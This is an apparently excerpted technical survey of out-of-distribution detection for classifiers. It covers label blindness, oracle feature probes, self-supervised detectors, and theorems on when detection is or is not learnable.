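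4. A foreign input can therefore have ordinary features and a confident label, while a familiar one can have unusual features or an uncertain label. Neither measurement tells us whether an input is foreign.

Suppose a network distinguishes cars from trucks by height alone, which is enough for every training image. A garden shed as tall as a truck then has the same feature value and logits as the truck, so any out-of-distribution score computed from them is also the same. A person would easily tell the two apart. Li and colleagues stress that the classifier misses the difference because it doesn't need it to separate cars from trucks, not because the task is inherently hard.

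The first step shows only that a network doesn't have to learn more than the training classes require. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and some of these may pick up other properties. The argument therefore shows that detection isn't guaranteed, but how often it fails is an empirical question.

### An oracle that has seen the foreign data

To estimate how much information the features contain for telling ImageNet images from foreign ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both kinds of image and tested it on other images of both kinds. A real detector has no such foreign examples to train on. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers, and the foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist.

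The researchers attribute the oracle's errors to indistinguishable features. They also measured how much irrelevant features hurt the Mahalanobis detector. They computed the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC, and compared the result with using all the features.

Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 78% with all the features and 88% with the selected ones, and the oracle has 93%. Of the 22 points between the detector's original score and a perfect one, indistinguishable features account for 7, irrelevant features for 10, and other causes for 5.

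In the real tests, selecting features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so the features contained most of what the detector had missed. But the selection required OOD data and didn't carry over to other datasets. On the smaller transformer, the 32 components that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

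Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which seems too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If some feature is near 0 in training images and near −3 or 3 in out-of-distribution ones, no single cut-off on that feature separates them, but a cut-off on its distance from 0 does. The oracle also uses only one layer, and a detector that uses earlier layers may have information that the oracle lacks.

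Small classifiers show the problem most plainly. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a two-dimensional plot, the dogs' features lay almost entirely on top of the cats'. (Such a plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so irrelevant features may explain some of the failure.)

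A network can also confuse things that look less alike than cats and dogs. In another test, a small convolutional network was trained on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

### Uncertainty about the label

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. The classifier divides its probability among these classes, so it is less certain even though the photograph is in-distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotators' labels to identify these images. Logit-based detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%.

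A classifier can also make the opposite error and be confident about a foreign image. On the "striped" class of Textures, logit-based detectors did about as well as guessing. This may be partly because some Textures images contain ImageNet objects. But detection was also poor across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, where the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the prediction all averaged more than 60%.

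Li and colleagues found the same thing in text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. Four logit-based scores accepted 95% to 96% of the pairs, about what guessing would achieve. But SNLI uses the same three labels, which weakens the example. The model may well judge these pairs correctly, and if so, there is little reason to reject them.

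Combining features and logits does not solve the problem, because two inputs with the same features also have the same logits. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### More data and larger models

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is correct, given limited data. Disagreement within an ensemble is one estimate of it. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited ID data, only one model would remain plausible, so the uncertainty would vanish for every input, including OOD ones.

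They tested this by training a new final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from an ImageNet network. They approximated the range of plausible weights with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the Gaussian narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

The argument from unlimited data assumes that the data eventually determine every weight. Suppose a prediction depends on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training image. No amount of this data can determine w₂, so the model stays uncertain about any input in which x₂ isn't zero. Large networks probably have many such undetermined weights, so some epistemic uncertainty may remain even with unlimited data. But it can help detect out-of-distribution inputs only if the network has a feature like x₂.

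Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on twelve networks of increasing size. Larger models have richer features, but even with the largest, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below a perfect score. The best of six real detectors scored lower than the oracle, and selecting features with the help of out-of-distribution data recovered much of that difference.

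The 5% is due to that network's features rather than to the task. With EVA02-L, the best detector in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison had an AUROC of 96.2% on the same foreign dataset, higher than the oracle's result with DINOv2.

Li and colleagues also tested the maximum softmax probability on 54 networks with different architectures and pretraining. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with classification accuracy up to about 75%, and varied more above that. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better than others of similar accuracy. This advantage is expected under the argument, because the out-of-distribution classes come from ImageNet-21k and these networks had already trained on them.

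### Detectors trained without labels

If the problem is that a classifier learns only what separates the labelled classes, training without labels might help. Self-supervised methods replace the labels with a task made from the images themselves, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. SimCLR, a common method, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. A distance in the resulting feature space can then serve as the OOD score.

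Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give conditions under which this must fail. Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when the two are independent. Suppose that:

- the input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂
- the surrogate task y₁ depends only on x₁
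- the learned representation z keeps everything in x that helps with y₁
- among all such representations, z minimises the loss L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁), where β weighs usefulness against compression

Then I(x₂; z) = 0, so the representation z contains no information about x₂. If the class labels depend only on x₂, z contains no information about them either. Yang, Yu and Desell call this condition label blindness.

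Representations that keep all the useful information have the same I(z; y₁), so among them the one that stores the least has the lowest loss. Suppose the training images show four people equally often, each with one of two expressions, and the surrogate task is to identify the person. Storing the person's identity takes 2 bits, and storing the expression as well takes 3. Both representations solve the task equally well, so the one without the expression has the lower loss.

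A further lemma shows that choosing different training classes doesn't help. If the training set includes only happy and sad faces, the mix of people stays the same, because identity and expression are independent. A detector that receives only the person's identity then gives a surprised face the same score as a happy face of the same person, so its AUROC is 50%.

Real training rarely compresses this completely, and real labels are rarely independent of everything else. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to cover the approximate case. When the question is simply whether an input is foreign, the inequality becomes

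H_b(e) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

where y is the correct answer, e is the detector's error rate and H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If half of the inputs are foreign, H(y) is 1 bit. A representation that carries 0.1 bits about the answer then leaves any detector wrong at least 32% of the time.

One step of the proof seems to need the extra assumption that z depends on x₁ alone for unseen inputs too. The loss depends only on training images, so a network that does not distinguish happy from sad but responds to surprise would have the same loss as one that does not respond to expressions at all. Without the assumption, the theorem does not rule out the first network. It shows only that training does nothing to make a network respond to a new expression, much as Li and colleagues argue for classifiers.

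### Adjacent OOD data

Ordinary benchmarks can hide label blindness, because a detector whose features capture only people's identities would still flag a photograph of a truck. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore proposed a test called adjacent OOD detection, in which the in-distribution and OOD images come from the same dataset. They withhold a random quarter of the classes, train on the rest, and average the results over three splits.

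They present the task as new, but it closely resembles the class splits used in open-set recognition. Their contribution is the choice of three datasets whose classes overlap heavily in appearance. The same face, for example, may appear with one expression from the training classes and another from outside them. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food.

The table gives AUROCs. The diffusion detector hides parts of an image and measures how well a diffusion model restores them. CLIPN is CLIP with additional training to recognise when a description doesn't fit an image.

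| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation task, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best variant for cars and food | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Most of the label-free detectors perform close to chance. But SimCLR with nearest neighbours, trained on the same faces, had an AUROC of 99.7% when the out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-10. Labels help, but the ordinary classifier still had an FPR@95 between 81% and 89%.

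CLIPN's results depend on its pretraining captions. These often name dishes and makes of car, and their pictures resemble the test images. But captions with the word "angry" often came with pictures without a face, such as one of a fist.

Features may still contain the information needed for detection when the AUROC is near 50%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* tested a text classifier trained without a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The best detector for that newsgroup had an AUROC of 57%, but a linear classifier trained with examples from it reached 91% on the same features. The label-free networks may have a similar problem with irrelevant features. For faces, though, Yang, Yu and Desell have some direct evidence of missing features, since a heatmap of a SimCLR network showed no strong response around the eyebrows and mouth.

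They also prove that a finite random sample can always miss a class, so no one can rule out adjacent OOD data entirely. The proof gives little indication of how large that risk is. For example, a class that makes up 1% of the population has about a 0.004% chance of being absent from 1,000 random images. Their better argument is that datasets aren't random samples in time, so a collection of disease images made today contains none of the diseases that will appear later.

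### How much of the problem remains

Many foreign inputs do differ in the features that a classifier learns. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph without fur, wheels or wings may activate an animal-and-vehicle classifier only weakly, even if the network has no feature for what the photograph shows. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, the gap between a linear classifier trained on foreign examples and the best ordinary detector was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and between 2 and 10 points for most near-OOD data.

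This explanation covers only inputs that lack the familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network doesn't capture. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes so similar to known ones that a network confidently confuses the two.

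Some information is lost only in the final layer, where a feature with a weight near zero barely affects the logit, however unusual its value. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) compares both the features and their weighted versions with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the top logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one example, the paper takes an ImageNet class and the foreign images that a network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for foreign ones, while the average *COSTARR* scores were 0.647 and 0.369. The method can recover information lost in the final layer, but not information that the features never contained.

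A detector can miss even plainly different images when all the training data comes from one narrow field. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the label-blindness proof to classifiers. If every training image is a tissue slide, being a slide doesn't help predict the label, so a fully compressed representation leaves it out. With a network trained on images of colon tissue, the maximum softmax probability detector accepted an average of 53.0% of images from other fields, including 38.2% of handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 12.5% on the same network, so the features still held some of the information needed to tell the fields apart.

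Broad pretraining largely solves this part of the problem. The table gives average FPR@95 over ten narrow datasets, including satellite images, food and playing cards.

| Detector | New classes, same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned DINOv2 | 61.9% | 25.4% |
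| Nearest neighbours, unmodified DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Unmodified DINOv2, then ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 detects images from other fields almost perfectly but is poor at detecting new classes within the same field. Fine-tuning reverses much of this. The last row combines the two networks. A nearest-neighbour filter on DINOv2's original features first rejects any image further away than 99% of the training images. A second nearest-neighbour detector, on the classifier's features, then checks the rest. The combination keeps most of DINOv2's advantage on other fields but still accepts nearly two-thirds of the images from new classes. The filter also depends on clean training data. On a collection of rock photographs that included some odd images, such as a marble countertop, the combined detector accepted 52.5% of images from other fields.

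A detector may also be useful if it catches the inputs that the classifier would get wrong, even if it can't tell which inputs are foreign. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that their score tends to be low for familiar images that the network misclassifies, because the score compares each image with the average for the wrong class. By this standard, it may also be reasonable to flag an ambiguous ImageNet photograph, or to accept a sentence pair from a new source that the model judges correctly. Li and colleagues themselves say that many applications need a model to cope with noisy images or data from a new hospital rather than flag them.

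Changing the goal doesn't help with new classes, because every label the classifier can give them is wrong. The network that confidently labeled dogs as trucks fails under both the original goal and the new one.

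## Proofs that no detector catches every shift

The impossibility proofs concern misses (OOD inputs that the detector accepts) and false alarms (ID inputs that it flags) together, because a detector that flags every input has no misses but is useless. The proofs hold even for a detector that works on the raw input, so they don't depend on what a classifier's features leave out.

### Different data with the same scores

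Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every score that discards information, meaning it can give different inputs the same value, fails on some distribution other than the training one.

Suppose the ID data consist of four equally common pictures, A, B, C and D. A detector gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 2. If a foreign source produces only A and C, equally often, its pictures also score 1 half the time and 2 half the time. The detector therefore flags the same share of ID and foreign pictures at any threshold, and its AUROC is 50%.

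The general proof builds the foreign distribution in the same way. For each score value, it makes some of the inputs with that value rarer and the others correspondingly more common. This changes the distribution of inputs but not of scores. The proof requires only that, for a set of scores with positive probability, ID inputs with the same score vary.

One might object that this foreign source is harmless, because it only shows familiar pictures in new proportions. But a score can also fail on inputs that the training distribution would never produce. Suppose ID inputs have two independent Gaussian features, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score is the distance from the centre, r = √(x₁² + x₂²). To make a foreign input, draw an ID input and move it to the point on the diagonal at the same distance, (r/√2, r/√2). For example, (−1.2, 0.9) moves to (1.06, 1.06),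 and both points have a score of 1.5. All the foreign inputs lie on a single ray, but their distances have the same distribution as before:

P(r > t) = exp(−t²/2)

A threshold of 2.45 on r, the distance from the origin, accepts 95% of both the ID and the OOD inputs. The likelihood does no better, because the log density is −log 2π − r²/2, which depends only on r. The typicality test uses only the likelihood, so it fails too. Larger batches don't help if the detector keeps only the scores, since a batch of OOD scores has the same distribution as a batch of ID scores.

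A detector that used direction as well as distance would catch all of these inputs, because a Gaussian sample has zero probability of falling exactly on the ray. The theorem therefore shows that each score fails on some foreign distribution, which another score may handle perfectly. It does not produce a single foreign distribution on which every detector fails.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the theorem by showing that two different foreign distributions can both have the same scores as the ID data, so one cannot tell from the score which kind of shift has occurred. In their tests on CIFAR-10 networks, common detectors separated most foreign data from ID data but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of foreign data. They therefore recommend using several measurements at once.

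Using several measurements can help when one of them fails. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) does this, but notes that the power of a combined test still depends on the foreign distribution. The proof also applies to a list of scores, as long as different inputs can share the same list. Even if the list preserves all the information in the input, the detector must reduce it to a yes-or-no decision, which discards almost all of that information.

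### Learning a detector from ID data

Any fixed score has a failing case, but a learning method could perhaps choose a suitable detector for each task. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, studied when this is possible. Their framework uses these terms:

- A domain is a pair of distributions, one for ID inputs and their labels and one for OOD inputs.
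- A domain space is the set of domains that the method might face.
- A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns each input either one of the K training classes or an extra label for "foreign".
- The hypothesis space H is the set of rules that the method can choose from, such as all those that a given network architecture can represent.

The risk of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its errors:

R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

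R_out is the average loss on OOD inputs, and this loss comes from misses. R_in is the average loss on ID inputs, which comes from false alarms and, if there are several classes, from wrong class labels. The weight α is the fraction of the detector's inputs that are OOD. The examples below have one training class, and every error has a loss of 1, so R_in is the false-alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate.

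A method A receives n labelled ID samples, S, and returns a hypothesis A(S). Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

average over S of [R_α(A(S)) − lowest R_α in H] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the domain space and every α, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The method gets no OOD samples and no information about α. Success means approaching the best rule in H, however bad that rule is. If H contained only the rule that flags everything, detection would be learnable.

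### The linear condition

Fang and colleagues derived a condition that must hold whenever detection is learnable:

lowest R_α = (1 − α)·(lowest R_in) + α·(lowest R_out)

Each minimum is over all hypotheses in H. The right-hand side can use a different hypothesis for each error, but the left-hand side must use the same one for both. The condition therefore holds only if a single hypothesis can bring both errors as close as we like to their separate minimums.

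To see why the condition is necessary, fix the number of training samples. Let a be the average ID error of the hypotheses that the method returns, and b their average OOD error. The training samples contain no information about α, so a and b are the same for every α, and the average risk, (1 − α)a + αb, is a straight line in α. If detection is learnable, this line approaches the lowest achievable risk at every α as the number of samples grows. The lowest achievable risk must therefore also be a straight line, running from the lowest ID error at α = 0 to the lowest OOD error at α = 1, which is what the condition requires.

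If there is only one possible domain, the condition is also sufficient, because the method can have a good hypothesis built in and ignore the training samples.

### Overlapping distributions

The condition can fail when ID and OOD data overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2, and OOD inputs evenly over the interval from 1 to 3. A detector can reach a false-alarm rate of zero by accepting every input, or a miss rate of zero by flagging every input. With α = 0.5, the linear condition would then require a hypothesis with zero risk, which is impossible because inputs between 1 and 2 can come from either distribution.

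No such hypothesis exists. A detector can safely accept inputs below 1 and flag those above 2, but half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs fall between 1 and 2. Accepting all inputs in this interval misses half of the OOD inputs, and flagging them all raises a false alarm on half of the ID inputs. However the detector divides the interval, its two error rates add up to at least 0.5, so their average is at least 0.25.

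The best rule also depends on α, because it is better to accept inputs in the overlap when OOD inputs are rare and to flag them when OOD inputs are common. A method cannot determine from ID samples alone which case applies.

This difficulty disappears if the method is given α in advance, as in the definition in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025). With α = 0.1, the best rule accepts the whole interval from 0 to 2 and has a risk of 0.05. A method that found this rule would count as successful even though it missed half of the OOD inputs. OOD detection can therefore be learnable when the distributions overlap, although it cannot be perfect.

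Overlap also explains why detection is not learnable over the space of all domains. Suppose two hypotheses in H disagree about whether some input x is OOD, and every ID and OOD input in a domain is x. One hypothesis makes no ID errors and the other makes no OOD errors, but every hypothesis has a risk of at least 0.5 when ID and OOD errors are weighted equally. The linear condition therefore fails, so detection is not learnable.

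The same kind of argument works for AUROC. Suppose the ID data consist of two equally common inputs, x and y. If the OOD data are always x, the best score ranks x as more foreign than y and has an AUROC of 75%, counting ties as half. If the OOD data are always y, the best AUROC is also 75%. A method that learned to detect both from the same ID samples would have to approach 75% against each, and so also against an equal mixture of the two. But that mixture is identical to the ID data, so every score has an AUROC of 50% against it.

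### VC dimension

Detection can fail to be learnable even when the ID and OOD distributions have separate supports and the hypothesis space H is small enough for ordinary learning.

The usual measure of the size of H is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For rules that accept or flag an input, it is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of decisions. Rules that accept one interval of the number line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two points but cannot accept the outer two of three points and flag the middle one.

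In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension means that, with enough labelled examples of both classes, each rule's error on the examples is close to its true error. A method can therefore learn by picking the rule with the fewest mistakes. In OOD detection, the training samples are all in-distribution, so they can reveal only false alarms. Many rules may accept every training sample, and a method can't tell from those samples which of these rules also accept OOD inputs.

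A finite VC dimension can even be an obstacle. Suppose each detector accepts the inputs in one interval and flags the rest. ID inputs are 1 or 3, equally often, and the OOD input is always 2. The interval from 1 to 3 gives no false alarms, and many other intervals give no misses, but no interval does both. Accepting 1 and flagging 2 and 3 gives the lowest possible risk at equal weights, which is 0.25. The linear condition therefore fails even though the ID and OOD supports don't overlap.

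Fang and colleagues generalised this argument. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough set of inputs has some pattern of decisions that no hypothesis can produce. They use the inputs that this pattern accepts as the ID data and the inputs that it flags as the OOD data. A hypothesis that accepts the whole set makes no ID errors, and for each OOD input, some hypothesis flags it. If detection were learnable, an extended form of the linear condition would require a single hypothesis to accept every ID input and flag every OOD input, but this is the pattern that no hypothesis can produce.

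The table lists the conditions under which their four theorems prove that detection is not learnable. A ranking function is a score that a method can choose when the aim is a high AUROC.

| Domain space | Measure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | Risk | At least two hypotheses disagree about whether some input is foreign |
| All domains | AUROC | Two ranking functions put some pair of inputs in opposite orders |
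| All domains with separate supports | Risk | For every input, some hypothesis flags it; the accept-or-flag rules have a finite VC dimension; there is no finite limit on how many inputs a hypothesis can accept |
| All domains with separate supports | AUROC | For every input, some ranking function rates it as more foreign than all others; the pairwise comparisons have a finite VC dimension d; there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs |

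Common detectors can meet these conditions. ReLU networks have a finite VC dimension, and Fang and colleagues show that the same is true of detectors with scores based on the softmax, ODIN's temperature scaling or the energy.

The third theorem applies to digital images even though there are only finitely many of them. The proof only requires a hypothesis that accepts at least two more inputs than the VC dimension. There are 256^3072 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, far more than the VC dimension of any network in use.

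### Separate supports without limits on the hypotheses

The theorems for separate supports leave open the case where the hypothesis space is so large that its VC dimension is infinite. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that allowing this many hypotheses doesn't help. Their detector may accept any region of the input space. They also relax the definition of learnability by letting the method know α and letting the number of samples it draws depend on the domain. They call the second relaxation non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires the same limit on the number of samples for every domain.

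Detection is still not learnable over all domains with separate supports. For every method, there is such a domain on which its average risk is at least α(1 − α). The proof has five steps:

1. Start with ID data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and OOD data far outside it. On this domain, the method almost always stops after some number of samples, M.
2. Make another domain by removing a tiny piece of the interval from the ID data and placing all the OOD data at a single point y inside the gap. The small amount of removed ID probability goes to a point elsewhere.
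3. If the gap is much shorter than 1/M, the first M samples almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method behaves as it did on the original domain.
4. Suppose the method's average risk is at most λ on every domain. It can then accept y with a probability of at most about λ/α, or its misses on the new domain would cost too much.
5. The gap could be anywhere, so this limit applies to every point between 0 and 1. On the original domain, the method must therefore flag an average of at least 1 − λ/α of the ID data.

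The last step gives λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α). The risk is therefore at least 0.25 when α = 0.5 and at least 0.09 when α = 0.1. The second bound is just below 0.10, the risk of a detector that accepts everything.

Garov and Chaudhuri note that the example can be changed to use only distributions with densities, which avoids the artificial-looking step of placing the OOD data at a single point. The difficulty arises because OOD data can lie in gaps too small to detect from the training sample.

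The example also shows why a finite VC dimension is not enough even when H contains a perfect rule for every domain. A rule that accepts everything except y is perfect if all the OOD data are at y. Rules of this kind have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them flags more than one input. In ordinary supervised learning, a single labelled example of y would identify the right rule. Without that example, no number of ID samples is enough for every possible gap. Garov and Chaudhuri used a set of rules like this to disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that detection is learnable if H is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains, for every domain, a hypothesis that comes close to both minimum errors.

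### A no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri also defined a VC dimension for the domain space. A domain space shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some domain has one group in its ID support and the other in its OOD support. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the domain space shatters, or infinite if there is no largest.

Their no-free-lunch theorem has two conditions:

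- the domain space has an infinite VC dimension
- whenever it contains a domain, it also contains every other domain with the same two supports, however the probability is spread within them

Uniform learnability is then impossible, whichever hypotheses the method may use.

Suppose a method draws 100 samples. The proof takes a set of 300 inputs that the domain space shatters, picks 200 at random as equally likely ID inputs, and makes the other 100 equally likely OOD inputs. (It may have to leave a negligible amount of probability elsewhere to fill out the supports.) The samples reveal at most 100 of the ID inputs. Among the rest are at least 100 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, and the samples contain nothing that distinguishes them. Accepting all of them misses every OOD input and gives a risk of α. Flagging all of them raises a false alarm on at least half of the ID data and gives a risk of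 at least (1 − α)/2. No other choice does better on average, so the risk on some domain is at least

min{α, (1 − α)/2}

A larger sample doesn't change this, because the proof can use a larger set of inputs. When OOD inputs make up a third of the total or less, the bound equals α, the risk of accepting everything, so in the worst case the training data don't help a detector improve on that risk.

The theorem applies even if OOD inputs are always at least a minimum distance from the ID data, as long as the ID data can spread over an unlimited region. Inputs can then be far enough apart that any of them could be ID or OOD.

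A finite VC dimension for the domain space doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable, so the converse of the theorem is false. In every domain of the example with tiny gaps, the OOD data are at a single point. No domain has two inputs in its OOD support, so the domain space cannot shatter two inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, yet detection isn't learnable even in the non-uniform sense.

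### A particular, known shift

Each proof fixes the score or the learning method before choosing the OOD data, so none shows that a particular shift is undetectable. If someone knows that the OOD inputs will be handwritten digits, the relevant domain space is much smaller, and they can choose or train a detector for digits.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothes and tested it on digits. After ordinary training, its likelihood had an AUROC of 9.7%. They then trained it to give clothes a high likelihood and digits a low one, which raised the AUROC to 100%. The average log-likelihood of unseen clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. This shows that the original failure was avoidable, but it does not solve the problem of unknown shifts, because the training used digits.

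They also think it is reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and house numbers have separate supports, in which case a perfect density model would detect every house number. On this view, the failures come from errors in the model, not from the impossibility theorem.

The errors can be very small. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 foreign ones. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the foreign images gives each a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than each ID image gets. The average log-likelihood of the ID images falls by only 0.01 nats, which could easily go unnoticed. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports are separate.

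Near-OOD data are more likely to overlap with the training data. The photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges, for example, could come from a collection of either. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they regard the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question. But the smallest possible error depends on how much the distributions overlap. At equal weights it is

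½ · ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

where p and q are the ID and OOD densities. The integral is 0.5 for the two intervals discussed earlier, which gives the error of 0.25. If it were 0.02, the best detector would have an average error of only 1%. Proving that two distributions overlap is therefore not enough to explain a detector that performs close to chance.

One response to the theorems is to narrow the task. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) considers only out-of-distribution data that differs in meaning from the training data, and cites the single-score theorem as the reason. This restriction removes many of the artificial cases but doesn't by itself guarantee that detection is learnable. The positive results need more precise assumptions, for example about the distance between the supports or the smoothness of the densities.

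The theorems also describe the worst domain in a set, while benchmark designers don't usually choose foreign data to defeat a particular detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that analysing average performance over domains would give more favourable results. They leave this analysis to future work, and it would need an assumption about which domains are likely.

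## Conditions under which detection can be learned

The impossibility proofs assume that OOD data can appear almost anywhere outside the ID support, including in gaps too small to find from a training sample. Detection becomes learnable under assumptions that rule out enough of these places. Fang et al. and Garov and Chaudhuri have proved results of this kind.

### How many samples are enough

Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every domain, while non-uniform learnability allows the method to use its own stopping rule for sampling. Both require the final risk to be within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, for chosen values of ε and δ.

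Suppose a team knows that OOD inputs are always more than 0.1 away from the ID support, so its detector can safely accept any input within 0.1 of a training sample, and it flags the rest. The ID data are spread evenly from 0 to an unknown length L. Each sample covers at most 0.2 units of the line, so 100 samples cover at most 20 units. That may be enough if L is 1, but if L is 1,000, the detector flags at least 98% of ID inputs. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every L, so detection isn't uniformly learnable.

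The problem is still non-uniformly learnable with a detector that never accepts an OOD input. False alarms are this detector's only errors, and ID samples are enough to measure them. Developers can therefore test the detector on fresh ID samples and collect more training data if it flags too many of them.

Detection is harder when the size of the gap between the supports is unknown. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed accepting everything within a radius r of a training sample and shrinking r as the number of samples grows. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the estimated support approaches the true one if r shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d), for n samples in d dimensions. For any single pair of distributions with separate supports, both error rates then tend to zero. Yet Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection isn't even non-uniformly learnable over all such pairs.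 The two results are compatible because nobody can tell from ID samples whether the radius is already smaller than the gap, and therefore whether the detector is good enough yet.

### Finitely many inputs

If there are only finitely many possible inputs and the ID and OOD supports don't overlap, a detector can work by memorisation. It accepts the inputs that appeared in training and flags all others. It never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate is the total probability of the ID inputs that didn't appear in training. With N possible inputs and n training samples, this rate is at most N/(e·n) on average. For 1,000 inputs and 100,000 samples, that is 0.37%.

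Memorising requires a very rich hypothesis space. Fang and colleagues consider a single training class and a hypothesis space in which at least one rule flags each input and one rule accepts everything. Detection is then learnable over all domains with separate supports if and only if the space contains every possible accept-or-flag rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. A memorising detector never needs that rule, because it has at least one training input to accept. With several classes, the detector can pass the inputs it accepts to an ordinary classifier. The proof for this case also assumes that the loss for confusing two training classes is no greater than the loss for flagging an ID input.

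In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have non-overlapping supports, ReLU networks can learn detection only if the input space is finite, and that a large enough network then suffices. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2024) extended the result to transformers in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*.

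Digital images meet the condition only because the number of possible images is finite, at 256^3072 for images of 32 × 32 pixels. The network would have to be able to produce nearly every pattern of decisions on these images, and the memorising detector would flag every new photograph of a dog. For one of the two transformer designs that Zhou and colleagues consider, the number of layers specified in the theorem grows exponentially with the size of the input. These results are correct for images but have no practical use.

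### A finite list of ID distributions

Fang and colleagues' other main result assumes a limit on the number of possible ID distributions instead of the number of inputs. It depends on a requirement they call compatibility. For each possible ID distribution and every ε > 0, the hypothesis space must contain a single rule that comes within ε of both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error for every possible OOD distribution. Someone who knew the ID distribution exactly could then choose a near-optimal rule without knowing the OOD distribution.

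Suppose the ID input is always 0 and the OOD input is either always −1 or always 1. If each rule can only accept everything on one side of a cut-off, then "accept above −0.5" rejects −1 and "accept below 0.5" rejects 1. Each case has a perfect rule, so the linear condition from the impossibility proofs holds for each domain separately. But no single cut-off rule accepts 0 and rejects both −1 and 1, so compatibility fails. Compatibility would hold if rules could also accept an interval, since "accept from −0.5 to 0.5" works in both cases.

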